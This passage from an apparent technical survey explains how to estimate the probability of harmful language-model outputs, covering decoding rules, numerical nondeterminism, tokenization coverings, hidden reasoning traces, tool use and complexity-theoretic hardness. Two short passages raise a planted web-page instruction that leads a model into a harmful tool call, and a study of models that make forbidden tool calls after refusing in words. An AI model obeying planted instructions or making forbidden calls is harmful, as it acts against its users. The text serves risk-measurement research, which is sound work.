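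A length limit can raise or lower the measured probability of harm. The judge may pass a reply that was cut off after a list of materials but before the instructions, even though it would have flagged the full version. It may also flag a reply that it would have passed if the limit hadn't removed a closing passage retracting the advice. The probability of a harmful completion is therefore a different quantity for a system with a length limit than for the same model allowed to finish, and a test at 500 tokens doesn't measure the risk of a product that allows 5,000.

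Evaluators can tell which completions were cut. vLLM's output includes a field for the reason generation finished and another for any stop string, which is text that ends generation when it appears. Suppose that 0.1 percent of completions end before the limit and are harmful, while 2 percent hit the limit. Without further information, the probability of harm if no completions had been cut could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.1 percent. Counting every cut completion as harmless means assuming the lowest value without stating it.

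### Rules that choose among whole completions

Some systems generate several candidates and return one. The model's next-token probabilities still describe how it generates each candidate, but the output also depends on how the complete candidates compare, and the product of a prefix's token probabilities contains no information about that.

Beam search, the oldest example, keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every possible token, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each two-token text has probability 0.3. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that two-token text has probability 0.36. The output starts with A with probability 0.6 under sampling and 1 under greedy decoding. Under beam search with two partial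 texts, the probability is 0, because the search returns the 0.36 text, which starts with B. The beam search result cannot be predicted from the first token's probabilities alone, since it also depends on the continuations.

In best-of-n selection, the system draws $n$ independent completions and returns the one with the highest score, usually from a separate model. For any set of completions with probability $P$ under a single draw, the probability that the returned text belongs to the set lies between

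$$P^n \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - (1 - P)^n.$$

The lower value applies if the scores always rank these completions last, since all $n$ draws must then come from them, and the upper value applies if the scores always rank them first, since one draw is then enough. With ten draws and an opening of probability 0.001, the range runs from $10^{-30}$ to about 0.00996. The upper bound is useful for safety work because it shows that best-of-n can multiply the probability of harm by at most $n$ under any scoring rule.

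An output filter that rejects some completions and has the model try again also alters the probabilities of openings. Let $A(y)$ be the probability that a completion passes the filter, given that it begins with $y$, and let $A$ be the overall probability of passing. The probability that the accepted output begins with $y$ is

$$\pi_q(y)\,\frac{A(y)}{A}.$$

In the toy model, a perfect filter rejects the 60 percent of "Sure" replies that are harmful. The probability of seeing "Sure" falls from 0.001 to $0.0004 / 0.9993001$, or about 0.0004003. If the system instead replaced each rejected reply with a fixed refusal, the probability would be exactly 0.0004. The filtered distribution's next-token probabilities are the old ones multiplied by $A(yv)/A(y)$ for each possible next token $v$. The chain rule still holds for them, but each $A(y)$ is a sum over all the completions that follow $y$, so the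 shortcut that made prefix probabilities easy to compute no longer works.

### The same model on different hardware

Even with every setting fixed, next-token probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and software used to compute them. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 0.1.

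Identical requests to a language model can give different results, usually because the batch size varies, as Horace He explains in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A server processes several users' requests together, and its programs split long sums differently depending on how many requests there are. Repeating exactly the same batch gives the same result, but users can't control who else is using the server. A common explanation had instead been that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

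Horace He asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and got 80 different completions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would give each of these prefixes probability 0 or 1 (ties aside). When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant GPU programs with versions that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 texts took 42 seconds with the replacements, compared with 26 seconds without them.

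*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) change the output. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a rounding difference at an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

For prefix probabilities, variation in the token probabilities matters more than variation in the generated text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times in batches of 2 to 16 on four kinds of processor and recorded the ten most probable tokens at each step. For about 90 percent of these tokens, the gap between the highest and lowest probability across runs was under 0.01 percent. Variation was substantial for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. Larger batches increased the variation, while the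 choice of processor made almost no difference.

Fu and colleagues call the effect on probabilities near 0 negligible, which is right for typical text but misleading for rare events. They also found that the scores behind the probabilities vary by similar amounts throughout the range. Adding 0.1 to a token's score, with the others unchanged, raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, an increase of 5 percent, and a probability of $10^{-6}$ to $1.105 \times 10^{-6}$. The second change is tiny in absolute terms but more than 10 percent in relative terms, and relative errors carry over when probabilities are multiplied.

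Larger differences appear between programs. Developers often generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and train the model with another, and the two disagree about the same weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap on about 12 million tokens for each of two models. They expressed it as a shift $\varepsilon$ in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If the programs give a token probabilities $p$ and $p'$, then

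$$\frac{p}{p'} = p + (1 - p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

For a rare token the ratio is close to $e^{\varepsilon}$, and for a near-certain token it is close to 1.

| Size of the log-odds shift | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Largest | 2.13 | 19.38 |

A shift of 0.69 in a rare token's score changes its probability by a factor of 2, and a shift of 2.04 changes it by a factor of nearly 8. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so a small rounding difference can change which ones it uses. The two programs chose the same sub-networks in all 24 layers at only 8 percent of positions. Even where the choices matched, the mixture-of-experts model's scores varied about three times as much as the dense model's, so different choices at the current position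 cannot fully explain the extra variation.

Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of $\varepsilon$ changed by less than a factor of two between tokens with a probability of about 0.3 and tokens that were almost certain. This supports using one error scale for ordinary text, but it doesn't directly test tokens with a probability of one in a million, which hardly ever appear in a sample of 12 million.

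### How small errors build up

Errors in the log-probabilities add up over a long prefix. If each token's error is independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, the total after 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.2, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in the probability. If every error is instead 0.02 in the same direction, the total is 2, and the probability is wrong by a factor of 7.4. Near-certain tokens add little error, so a predictable prefix accumulates less than an uncertain one of the same length.

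*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) models the differences between programs as shifts of at most some small $\epsilon_{\max}$ in each score. A token's log-probability can then change by at most $2\epsilon_{\max}$, because the token's own score may fall while all the others rise. For a prefix of $k$ tokens, the two programs' probabilities differ by a factor of at most $e^{2k\epsilon_{\max}}$. With $\epsilon_{\max} = 0.01$, this bound is about 1.5 for 20 tokens and about 500 million for 1,000. It is a worst case, and it holds only if the score shifts stay within $\epsilon_{\max}$. Yu and colleagues measured shifts of up to 1.00 in individual tokens' log-probabilities for their dense model and 10.47 for the mixture-of-experts model, which are far too large for the bound to be useful.

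In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer competition mathematics questions and compared the probabilities that two programs computed for each full response. The gap between the probabilities widened as responses grew longer. The researchers attribute it to BF16, a common 16-bit number format whose next value after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 uses more of its bits for precision and fewer for range, so its next value after 1 is about 1.00098. With FP16, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller.

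A finer format makes each rounding error smaller, but two programs can also agree by making the same errors. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that two programs that both store numbers in BF16 can still differ if one rounds an intermediate result that the other keeps at higher precision. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that closely matching the operations produced identical probabilities from a model split over four GPUs and a training program that used no such split. Such agreement makes a prefix probability reproducible, but both programs' results may still differ from what exact arithmetic would give.

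A live service with a changing load has no single set of next-token probabilities. Suppose the service is equally likely to be in either of two states and stays in that state for the whole request. Each token of a two-token prefix has probability 0.001 in one state and 0.002 in the other. The prefix then has probability $(0.001^2 + 0.002^2)/2 = 2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Multiplying the average token probabilities would give $0.0015^2 = 2.25 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 10 percent too low. The correct calculation multiplies within each state and then averages across states, so it requires knowing how often the service is in each one.

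## When the visible text is not a prefix of the sampled tokens

The product formula gives the probability that the sampled tokens begin with a given sequence, but a user sees characters, and several token sequences can produce the same characters. In models that reason before answering, the visible reply also follows a long reasoning passage that the user may never see. In both cases, the probability that the reply begins with "Sure" is a sum of prefix probabilities. Programs can usually compute or approximate the sum over token sequences, but the sum over reasoning passages has far too many terms.

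### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer splits a text in one standard way, the canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary usually allows others. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but a model could also generate the word as "Tok", "en" and "s". *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 ways to write this word with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than $10^{267}$ ways to write the paper's abstract. A token can also run past the end of the text. A reply whose first token is "surely" begins with the letters "sure", even though the model never generated the token "sure".

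Suppose that only three token sequences can produce a reply that begins with "sure":

| Opening tokens | Probability |
|---|---|
| "sure" | 0.020 |
| "surely" | 0.005 |
| "su", "re" | 0.0003 |
| Any of these | 0.0253 |

The text prefix has probability 0.0253, and counting only the token "sure" underestimates it by 21 percent. The three probabilities can be added because no completion begins in more than one of these ways. A completion that spells "surely" with the tokens "sure" and "ly" belongs only to the first row. An evaluator who wants the probability of the word "sure" but not "surely" would have to subtract the probability of such completions.

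Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, call the set of such token sequences a covering. A sequence belongs to the covering $\mathcal{C}(s)$ of a text $s$ if its text begins with $s$, but would stop short of the end of $s$ without the last token. Then

$$P(\text{text begins with } s) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}(s)} \pi(t).$$

Every output that begins with $s$ belongs to exactly one of the prefix events in the sum, because its text first reaches the end of $s$ at exactly one token, and the tokens up to and including that one form a member of the covering. The covering is finite as long as every token adds at least one character, because no member can then have more tokens than $s$ has characters.

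The covering can still be large. For GPT-2 and the text "Hello, worl", it has 36,608 members. The most probable member ends with the token " world" and accounts for about 98 percent of the text's total probability. The most probable member that stops exactly at the "l" ranks seventh, with about 0.002 percent. Using that sequence alone would underestimate the probability of the text by a factor of about 56,000.

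The same mistake affects conditional probabilities. Given "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 continues with " one" with probability 0.98. If the prompt ends with an extra space, the probability of "one" as the next token is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, because GPT-2's usual token for the word includes the space before it. An evaluator could get a similarly misleading result by forcing a reply to begin with "Sure, here is" followed by a space, then measuring what comes next.

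### Adding up the tokenizations

Geh and colleagues prove that computing the total probability of all tokenizations of a text is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. A program can easily count the tokenizations by representing them all in a compact diagram, but adding up their probabilities is hard because the model's next-token probabilities can depend on how the earlier text splits into tokens. The proof relies on specially constructed probabilities, so it doesn't rule out good approximations for real models.

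One shortcut is to ignore token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. A sequence is valid if converting it to text and tokenizing the text again returns the same sequence. Developers normally train models only on valid sequences, so a trained model should rarely generate invalid ones. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) assume that invalid sequences have probability 0 in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*. This makes the covering much smaller. The text before the last token then has a single valid tokenization, so the program only needs to try each possible starting point for the last token and each token that fits there. In the example above, "su" followed by "re" would be invalid if the tokenizer writes "sure" as one token. The method would then give 0.025, which is 1.2 percent too low.

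*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteSampler, which makes the same assumption and uses the fact that valid sequences differ only near the end of the text. For random 100-character passages, a model processes 23.51 tokens on average to read the canonical tokenization. ByteSampler needs 24.24, the method of Phan and colleagues needs 72.99 (or 25.61 if it reuses earlier computations), and the full covering would need about $2 \times 10^{30}$.

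Hayase and colleagues also tested how well a small model, OLMo2-1B, predicts the next character of English text that breaks off at an arbitrary point. Tokenizing the text as it stood and predicting the next character from those tokens gave an average error of 6.94 bits per character. With ByteSampler the error was 0.87 bits, close to the 0.85 bits of ordinary token prediction.

Vieira and colleagues' method allows invalid sequences. It builds the covering one character at a time and keeps only the $K$ most probable groups of sequences, where the sequences in a group differ only in their last token. Leaving out members of the covering can only reduce the sum, so the result is a lower bound on the text's probability. In their tests, the next-character probabilities changed little once $K$ reached 8. But Hayase and colleagues found that with $K = 1$ the method ran out of candidates on 25.6 percent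 of 100-byte texts, compared with 1.47 percent for $K = 3$.

The share of probability outside the canonical tokenization varies with the text. For most of the strings that Geh and colleagues examined, the canonical tokenization held nearly all of the probability. For "Hypnopaturist", however, it held only 0.04 percent, while another tokenization held 99.48 percent. When models generated text freely, longer outputs were less likely to have canonical tokenization. Most of the non-canonical outputs were not ordinary English, and many were computer code or used unusual characters.

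Small per-byte differences can also add up over a long text. When Hayase and colleagues blocked invalid next tokens, the average log-probability that OLMo2-1B gave to real text rose by only 0.00029 per byte, which multiplies the probability of a 1,000-byte text by about 1.3. Vieira and colleagues found a much larger gap on the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set. Llama-3.1-8B's average surprisal (its negative log-probability in base 2) was 0.66 bits per byte for the canonical tokenization and 0.53 with the covering. Over 100 bytes, that gap would change the probability by a factor of several thousand. The two experiments used different models and texts, so neither figure can be safely applied to a new case. The correction may be negligible for a short English opening and large for a long output such as the specific dangerous instructions that Jones and colleagues scored.

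Sampling tokenizations at random is a poor substitute for adding up the likely ones. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, compared two estimates of the total probability of a text's noncanonical tokenizations. The first used importance sampling, drawing 1,000 tokenizations from a version of the model restricted to the target text and reweighting them to correct for the restriction. The second added up the probabilities of 1,000 distinct tokenizations, starting with those that split a single canonical token in two. This sum cannot exceed the true total, yet importance sampling gave a lower value in 52 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model and task. Importance sampling is correct on average, so rare large overestimates must balance the frequent underestimates.

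To match a system that samples tokens, one has to apply temperature and truncation settings such as top-p to the token probabilities before summing them. Hayase and colleagues point out that applying top-p to characters gives a different distribution from applying it to tokens.

### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

Researchers call a reasoning model's intermediate reasoning a trace. An end marker separates it from the answer. Many services hide the trace from users. Let $z$ be a trace with its end marker, and let $a$ be the token sequence with which the answer begins. The probability of this opening is

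$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(a \mid x, z).$$

Each term is an ordinary prefix probability, and the events don't overlap because each output has only one first end marker. But a trace can be thousands of tokens long, so there are far too many traces to list. Computing the probability of a visible answer's opening is therefore difficult for the same reason as computing the probability of a property of the whole completion. If the opening is given as text, the second factor is also a sum, over a covering, but it has few terms by comparison.

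No single trace can replace the sum over traces. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes that making the model answer without a trace gives a different probability. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced each trace with traces of similar length from other questions, and the average probability of the original answer fell for every model tested. Even a trace from the right prompt may be unrepresentative. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that the same prompt can lead to qualitatively different traces, so reliable conclusions require examining many traces.

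The natural estimate samples the traces but not the answers. For each of $n$ sampled traces, one computes $g(z) = \pi(a \mid x, z)$, the exact probability of the opening after that trace, and then averages:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(z_i).$$

The alternative is to let the model write an answer after each trace and count how many answers begin with $a$. Let $H = 1$ for a hit and $H = 0$ for a miss. After trace $z$, a hit has probability $g(z)$, so both methods give $P$ on average. Their variances for a single trace are

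$$\operatorname{Var}(H) = P - P^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(g(Z)) = \mathbb{E}[g(Z)^2] - P^2.$$

Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, $g^2 \le g$, so $\mathbb{E}[g(Z)^2] \le \mathbb{E}[g(Z)] = P$. Averaging exact probabilities, a technique called Rao–Blackwellization, therefore never has a larger variance than counting hits. The reduction in variance is $\mathbb{E}[g(Z)(1 - g(Z))]$, which measures how uncertain the opening still is after the trace. With $n$ independent traces, both variances and the reduction shrink by a factor of $n$.

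If the opening has probability $10^{-6}$ after every trace, computing that probability after a single trace gives the exact answer, while counting occurrences takes a million samples on average to produce one hit.

Researchers already use this idea in other settings. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) rewards a model in training with the exact probability of the correct answer after its sampled trace, instead of sampling an answer and checking whether it is correct. The paper proves that this reduces the variance of the training signal. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) averages over sampled traces to find answers that many traces support, even if no single trace makes them especially likely. *BEAVER* computes bounds that are certain for each sampled trace, but its conclusions about all traces are statistical.

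### When a rare trace carries most of the probability

Averaging fails when the traces that matter are too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose that one trace in 10,000 makes the opening certain, while after every other trace it has probability $10^{-8}$. The true probability is

$$0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9999 \times 10^{-8} \approx 0.00010001.$$

A sample of 1,000 traces contains none of the important kind with probability $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$.

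| Important traces among 1,000 | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0.00000001 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.00100001 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | at least 0.002 |

The most likely estimate is 10,000 times too low, and the next most likely is ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but none of the possible values is close to the truth. The low estimate also looks reliable, because all 1,000 sampled probabilities are identical and their standard error is therefore zero. A tester who counted hits would probably report none in 1,000, which readers can more easily recognize as the limit of a small sample. A sample would need about 30,000 traces to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the important kind.

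The variance theorem still holds in this example but is almost useless, because $g$ is either nearly 0 or exactly 1. Little uncertainty remains after the trace, so the two methods have almost the same variance.

Real traces show some of this all-or-nothing behavior. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), multimodal models reasoned about and answered each of 200 math problems several times in a row, with all previous rounds in context. After one round, the probability of the answer tokens rose close to 1. The paper argues that an ordinary trace that builds toward a conclusion has the same effect to a lesser degree.

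*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a related result for decisions to comply with or refuse a request. Researchers sampled eight traces per prompt, cut them off at various points and compared the possible continuations. The continuations varied little even when only the first 20 percent of a trace was kept, so in most cases the prompt or the first part of the trace had already settled the decision. But eight traces per prompt are far too few to reveal a kind of trace that occurs once in 10,000, and the experiment therefore doesn't show how common the dangerous case is.

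### Tools and conversations

Many systems let a model call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and add the results to the text before the model continues. In a conversation, the user's messages enter the text in the same way. Let $m_1, m_2, \dots$ be the passages that the model writes and $o_1, o_2, \dots$ the passages from outside. The probability of a whole exchange is

$$p(m_1 \mid x)\; e(o_1 \mid x, m_1)\; p(m_2 \mid x, m_1, o_1)\; e(o_2 \mid x, m_1, o_1, m_2) \cdots$$

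The model supplies every factor $p$ exactly. The factors $e$ describe how the tool or the user responds, and nobody can compute them for a live website or a person. Running the model over a complete transcript also produces probabilities for the text from the tool or user, but these don't belong in the product because they measure how well the model predicts a search result, for example, rather than how likely the search engine is to return it.

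The probability of the model's next passage given everything so far can still be computed exactly, but the risk of a system with tools also depends on what the tools return. Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction with probability 0.001. If it does, the model begins a harmful tool call with probability 0.3, and otherwise with probability $10^{-6}$. The overall probability is about 0.000301. If planted instructions became ten times as common, it would rise to about 0.003, even though the model had not changed.

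Evaluators can sample tool results or user messages and average the exact probabilities of what the model does next. The variance argument applies unchanged, but the sample can still miss rare inputs that matter. A sample of 500 pages would contain no planted instruction about 61 percent of the time, and the estimate would then be $10^{-6}$. Replaying recorded conversations, as OpenAI does, avoids having to model the user, but the people in those conversations were responding to the old model and might have written something else to a new one.

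In a conversation, a program may store the model's reply as text and tokenize it again for the next turn. The model may then receive different tokens from those it generated, so an exact calculation has to use the tokens it receives.

When a model uses tools, the harmful act may be a call that no user sees, so the opening of the visible text can be a poor guide. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that refuse in words also refrain from harmful tool calls, tracks cases in which the trace explicitly mentions a risk and the model makes a forbidden call anyway. It finds these cases by searching for set phrases, so it misses traces that describe the risk in other words. *BEAVER* cites work that certifies the risks of multi-turn conversations and of tool selection, but those certificates are based on sampling.

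### Models that do not write from left to right

A common type of diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, often in an order that depends on the model's confidence. At each step, the model gives probabilities for every blank position, based on the positions already filled. Multiplying the probabilities of the first few positions does not generally give the probability of the opening.

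Suppose a diffusion model has learned that a two-word reply is either "Yes please" or "No thanks", with equal probability. Before either position is filled, both possible words at each position have probability 1/2. If the model fills both positions at once, "Yes please" has probability 1/4, and so does "Yes thanks". If it fills one position and then predicts the other from it, "Yes please" has probability 1/2. The probability of the opening thus depends on the filling schedule. In a longer text, the model may also fill later positions before the opening is complete, so an exact calculation would have to sum over everything that could appear there. Some diffusion models generate blocks of text from left to right. The chain rule then applies from one block to the next, but the same difficulty remains within each block.

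## Why properties of whole completions are hard to compute

Computing the probability that a whole completion has some property, such as harmfulness, requires a sum over everything the model might write next. Hidden reasoning causes a similar difficulty for prefix probabilities, since it replaces a short product with a sum over everything the model might write before the prefix. One can organize the sum over continuations around the continuation value $g(y)$ of a prefix $y$, which is the probability that a completion beginning with $y$ will have the property. In the toy model of the first section, the continuation value is 0.6 after "Sure" and 0.0001 after "No".

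### A recursion over next tokens

After the prefix $y$, the model draws one more token $v$, and the longer prefix $yv$ has a continuation value of its own. Averaging over the possible tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, gives

$$g(y) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid y)\, g(yv).$$

Once the completion has ended, $g$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, rather than an average. Before the first token, $g$ is the probability that a completion has the property, which is what we want to compute. In the toy model, this probability is 0.0006999.

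For a prefix event, the continuation value is 0 as soon as a token differs from the required opening and 1 once the opening is complete, so the recursion reduces to the chain rule product. Harmfulness can rarely be determined this early, so the recursion has to run to the end of every completion.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. There are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of ten tokens, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years to check them all.

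### Simple questions with enormous sums

The sum can be this large even when the judge is simple. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) studies predictive queries, which are questions about the future of a sequence that one can answer by looking for particular tokens. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of model evaluations needed for an exact answer grows as follows.

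| Query | Growth in cost |
|---|---|
| Which token comes next? | constant |
| Which token comes $K$ steps from now? | $V^{K-1}$ |
| Does token *a* first appear at step $K$? | $(V-1)^{K-1}$ |
| Does *a* appear before *b*, within $K$ steps? | $(V-2)^K$ |
| Does *a* appear exactly $n$ times in $K$ steps? | $\binom{K}{n}(V-1)^{K-n}$ |

For a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one, the second query takes about $KV^2$ operations. With 100 tokens and ten steps, that is 100,000 operations instead of $10^{18}$. Dynamic programming makes this possible by solving each repeated subproblem once. Two histories that end in the same token have the same probabilities for what comes next, so a program can add their probabilities and carry forward 100 numbers instead of a growing set of histories. A neural language model may give different next-token probabilities after every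 history, so the program can't merge histories in this way.

Boyd and colleagues also tried approximations on GPT-2, using about a thousand model evaluations for each query. They estimated the probability that a given token would first appear at the fourth step, which is a very short horizon. Adding up the most probable matching sequences gave a median relative error of 82 percent, while importance sampling, which reweights samples from another distribution, gave 13 percent. Both methods relied on expressing the query as a list of allowed tokens for each position. The question of whether a reply is harmful can't be expressed this way.

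### Counting solutions with a language model

A sum with many terms can sometimes be computed efficiently, as with the probability of a prefix. But Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that under a standard assumption, no general and efficient method exists for computing the probability of even a very simple property, that a completion ends at exactly a given position.

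The proof turns a logic problem into a language model. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". An assignment gives each variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. #SAT is to count the satisfying assignments, and it is the standard example of a #P-hard problem.

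Take a formula with $m$ variables, written as a series of clauses that must all hold. Pachet and Roy construct a model that generates text as follows:

1. For the first $m$ tokens, it writes 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. These tokens encode a random assignment, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. It then checks the assignment. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model writes the end-of-sequence token at position $m+1$.
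3. If not, it writes one of two filler tokens at position $m+1$ and the end-of-sequence token at position $m+2$.

Each assignment has probability $1/2^m$, and the text ends at position $m+1$ only if the assignment satisfies the formula. Therefore

$$P(\text{end at position } m+1) = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^m}.$$

Consider the formula ($v_1$ or $v_2$) and (not $v_1$ or $v_3$), which has three variables and so eight assignments.

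| $v_1v_2v_3$ | $v_1$ or $v_2$ | not $v_1$ or $v_3$ | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 001 | false | true | filler |
| 010, 011 | true | true | end of sequence |
| 100, 110 | true | false | filler |
| 101, 111 | true | true | end of sequence |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the model stops at the fourth position with probability 1/2. The continuation values after two tokens are 0 for 00, 1 for 01, and 1/2 for both 10 and 11, which also average 1/2.

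This model is easy to run, since its description is about as long as the formula and checking one assignment takes little time. But multiplying its stopping probability by $2^m$ gives the number of satisfying assignments, so computing that probability is at least as hard as #SAT.

### What the hardness result assumes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions they can check. SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the stopping probability for every model in Pachet and Roy's class.

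Nobody has proved P ≠ NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The next day, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The result does not show that the computation takes exponential time. That claim depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes. The algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of formulas with $n$ variables and three variables per clause, and the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than $n$. This running time is still far from polynomial, so Pachet and Roy's theorem is unaffected. The algorithm also does not help in practice so far. OpenAI found a similar algorithm independently, and Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts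 to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

### Small additive error and small relative error

If a small additive error is acceptable, we can estimate the probability by sampling completions instead of computing the enormous sum over all of them. An additive error of at most 0.01 means that the estimate is within 0.01 of the true probability. The number of samples needed depends on the permitted error and the desired confidence, but not on the number of possible completions.

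For rare events, such an estimate can have a small additive error and still be useless. Suppose a formula with 50 variables has one satisfying assignment. The stopping probability is then $2^{-50}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-16}$, and a thousand samples will almost certainly give an estimate of 0. The additive error of that estimate is less than $10^{-15}$, but its relative error is 100 percent.

No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a small relative error unless P = NP. An algorithm that always returned a number between half and twice the true probability would return 0 exactly when the probability is 0. In Pachet and Roy's construction, the probability is 0 if the formula has no satisfying assignment and at least $2^{-m}$ if it has one, so the algorithm would solve SAT. The same argument applies to any guaranteed relative error below 100 percent. For randomized algorithms that may occasionally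 fail, the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm solves SAT, which most complexity theorists also believe.

This argument is separate from #P-hardness, which concerns exact answers. Some #P-hard counting problems can be approximated well. For example, counting the assignments that satisfy at least one of a list of "and" conditions is #P-hard, but a randomized algorithm can get within 1 percent of the answer in polynomial time. The number of assignments that satisfy a SAT formula can't be approximated this way because it is hard to tell whether there are any.

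With a small change to the construction, the argument also holds for language models with a softmax output, which never give any token probability exactly 0. After an assignment that does not satisfy the formula, the model now stops at position $m+1$ with probability $4^{-m}$. With 20 variables, the total stopping probability is about $10^{-12}$ if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least about $10^{-6}$ if it is satisfiable, so an estimate within a factor of two would still distinguish the two cases.

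Plain sampling can still estimate the probability with a small relative error when the event is common. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as the reciprocal of the probability, and in this construction the reciprocal can be as large as $2^m$.

### How far the result reaches

In Pachet and Roy's theorem, the model is part of the input, so an algorithm has to work for every model in the class, including models built to encode a difficult formula. The theorem is therefore about the worst case and does not show that any particular trained model or property is hard. Once the model, prompt, judge and length limit are fixed, the answer is a single number. A program that prints this number would run instantly, even if nobody knows what the number is.

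Pachet and Roy suggest that their results help explain why language models miss a requested syllable count by one. The results are consistent with such mistakes but are weak evidence about their cause, because a trained model can also fail at problems that have fast exact algorithms, and ordinary sampling doesn't compute the probabilities that exact conditioning requires.

Training does not remove this difficulty in general, however. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) makes the formula part of the text, so a single distribution covers all formulas. A score proportional to the probability of any complete text is easy to compute, but some of the next-token probabilities are NP-hard to compute or even approximate. Autoregressive models generate text from such next-token probabilities. To match this distribution, they would need a number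 of parameters that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, however much data and computation went into training. The assumption behind this result is again stronger than P ≠ NP, because it must also rule out solving SAT in polynomial time with a limited amount of precomputed information.

One could try to build a second model that generates only the harmful completions of the first, with the same relative probabilities. As with the output filter described earlier, its exact next-token probabilities would depend on continuation values, which are hard to compute. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, no other construction always works either, because there is a polynomial-time model and a polynomial-time yes-or-no property for which no polynomial-time autoregressive model can generate exactly the possible completions that have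 the property.

Worst-case results do not show how often hard cases arise. Logical formulas, for example, vary greatly in difficulty. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) draws its test problems from random formulas whose ratio of clauses to variables is close to a known threshold, because SAT solvers are slow there. Random formulas far from the threshold would have been a much weaker test.

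Some distributions are hard on average. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents about factoring large numbers. A program can easily produce them by choosing two random primes and multiplying them. A model that writes the product before the factors has to factor it, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for nearly all products of large random primes. Under that assumption, the output distribution of any ordinary language model is almost completely different from the intended one once the numbers are long enough.

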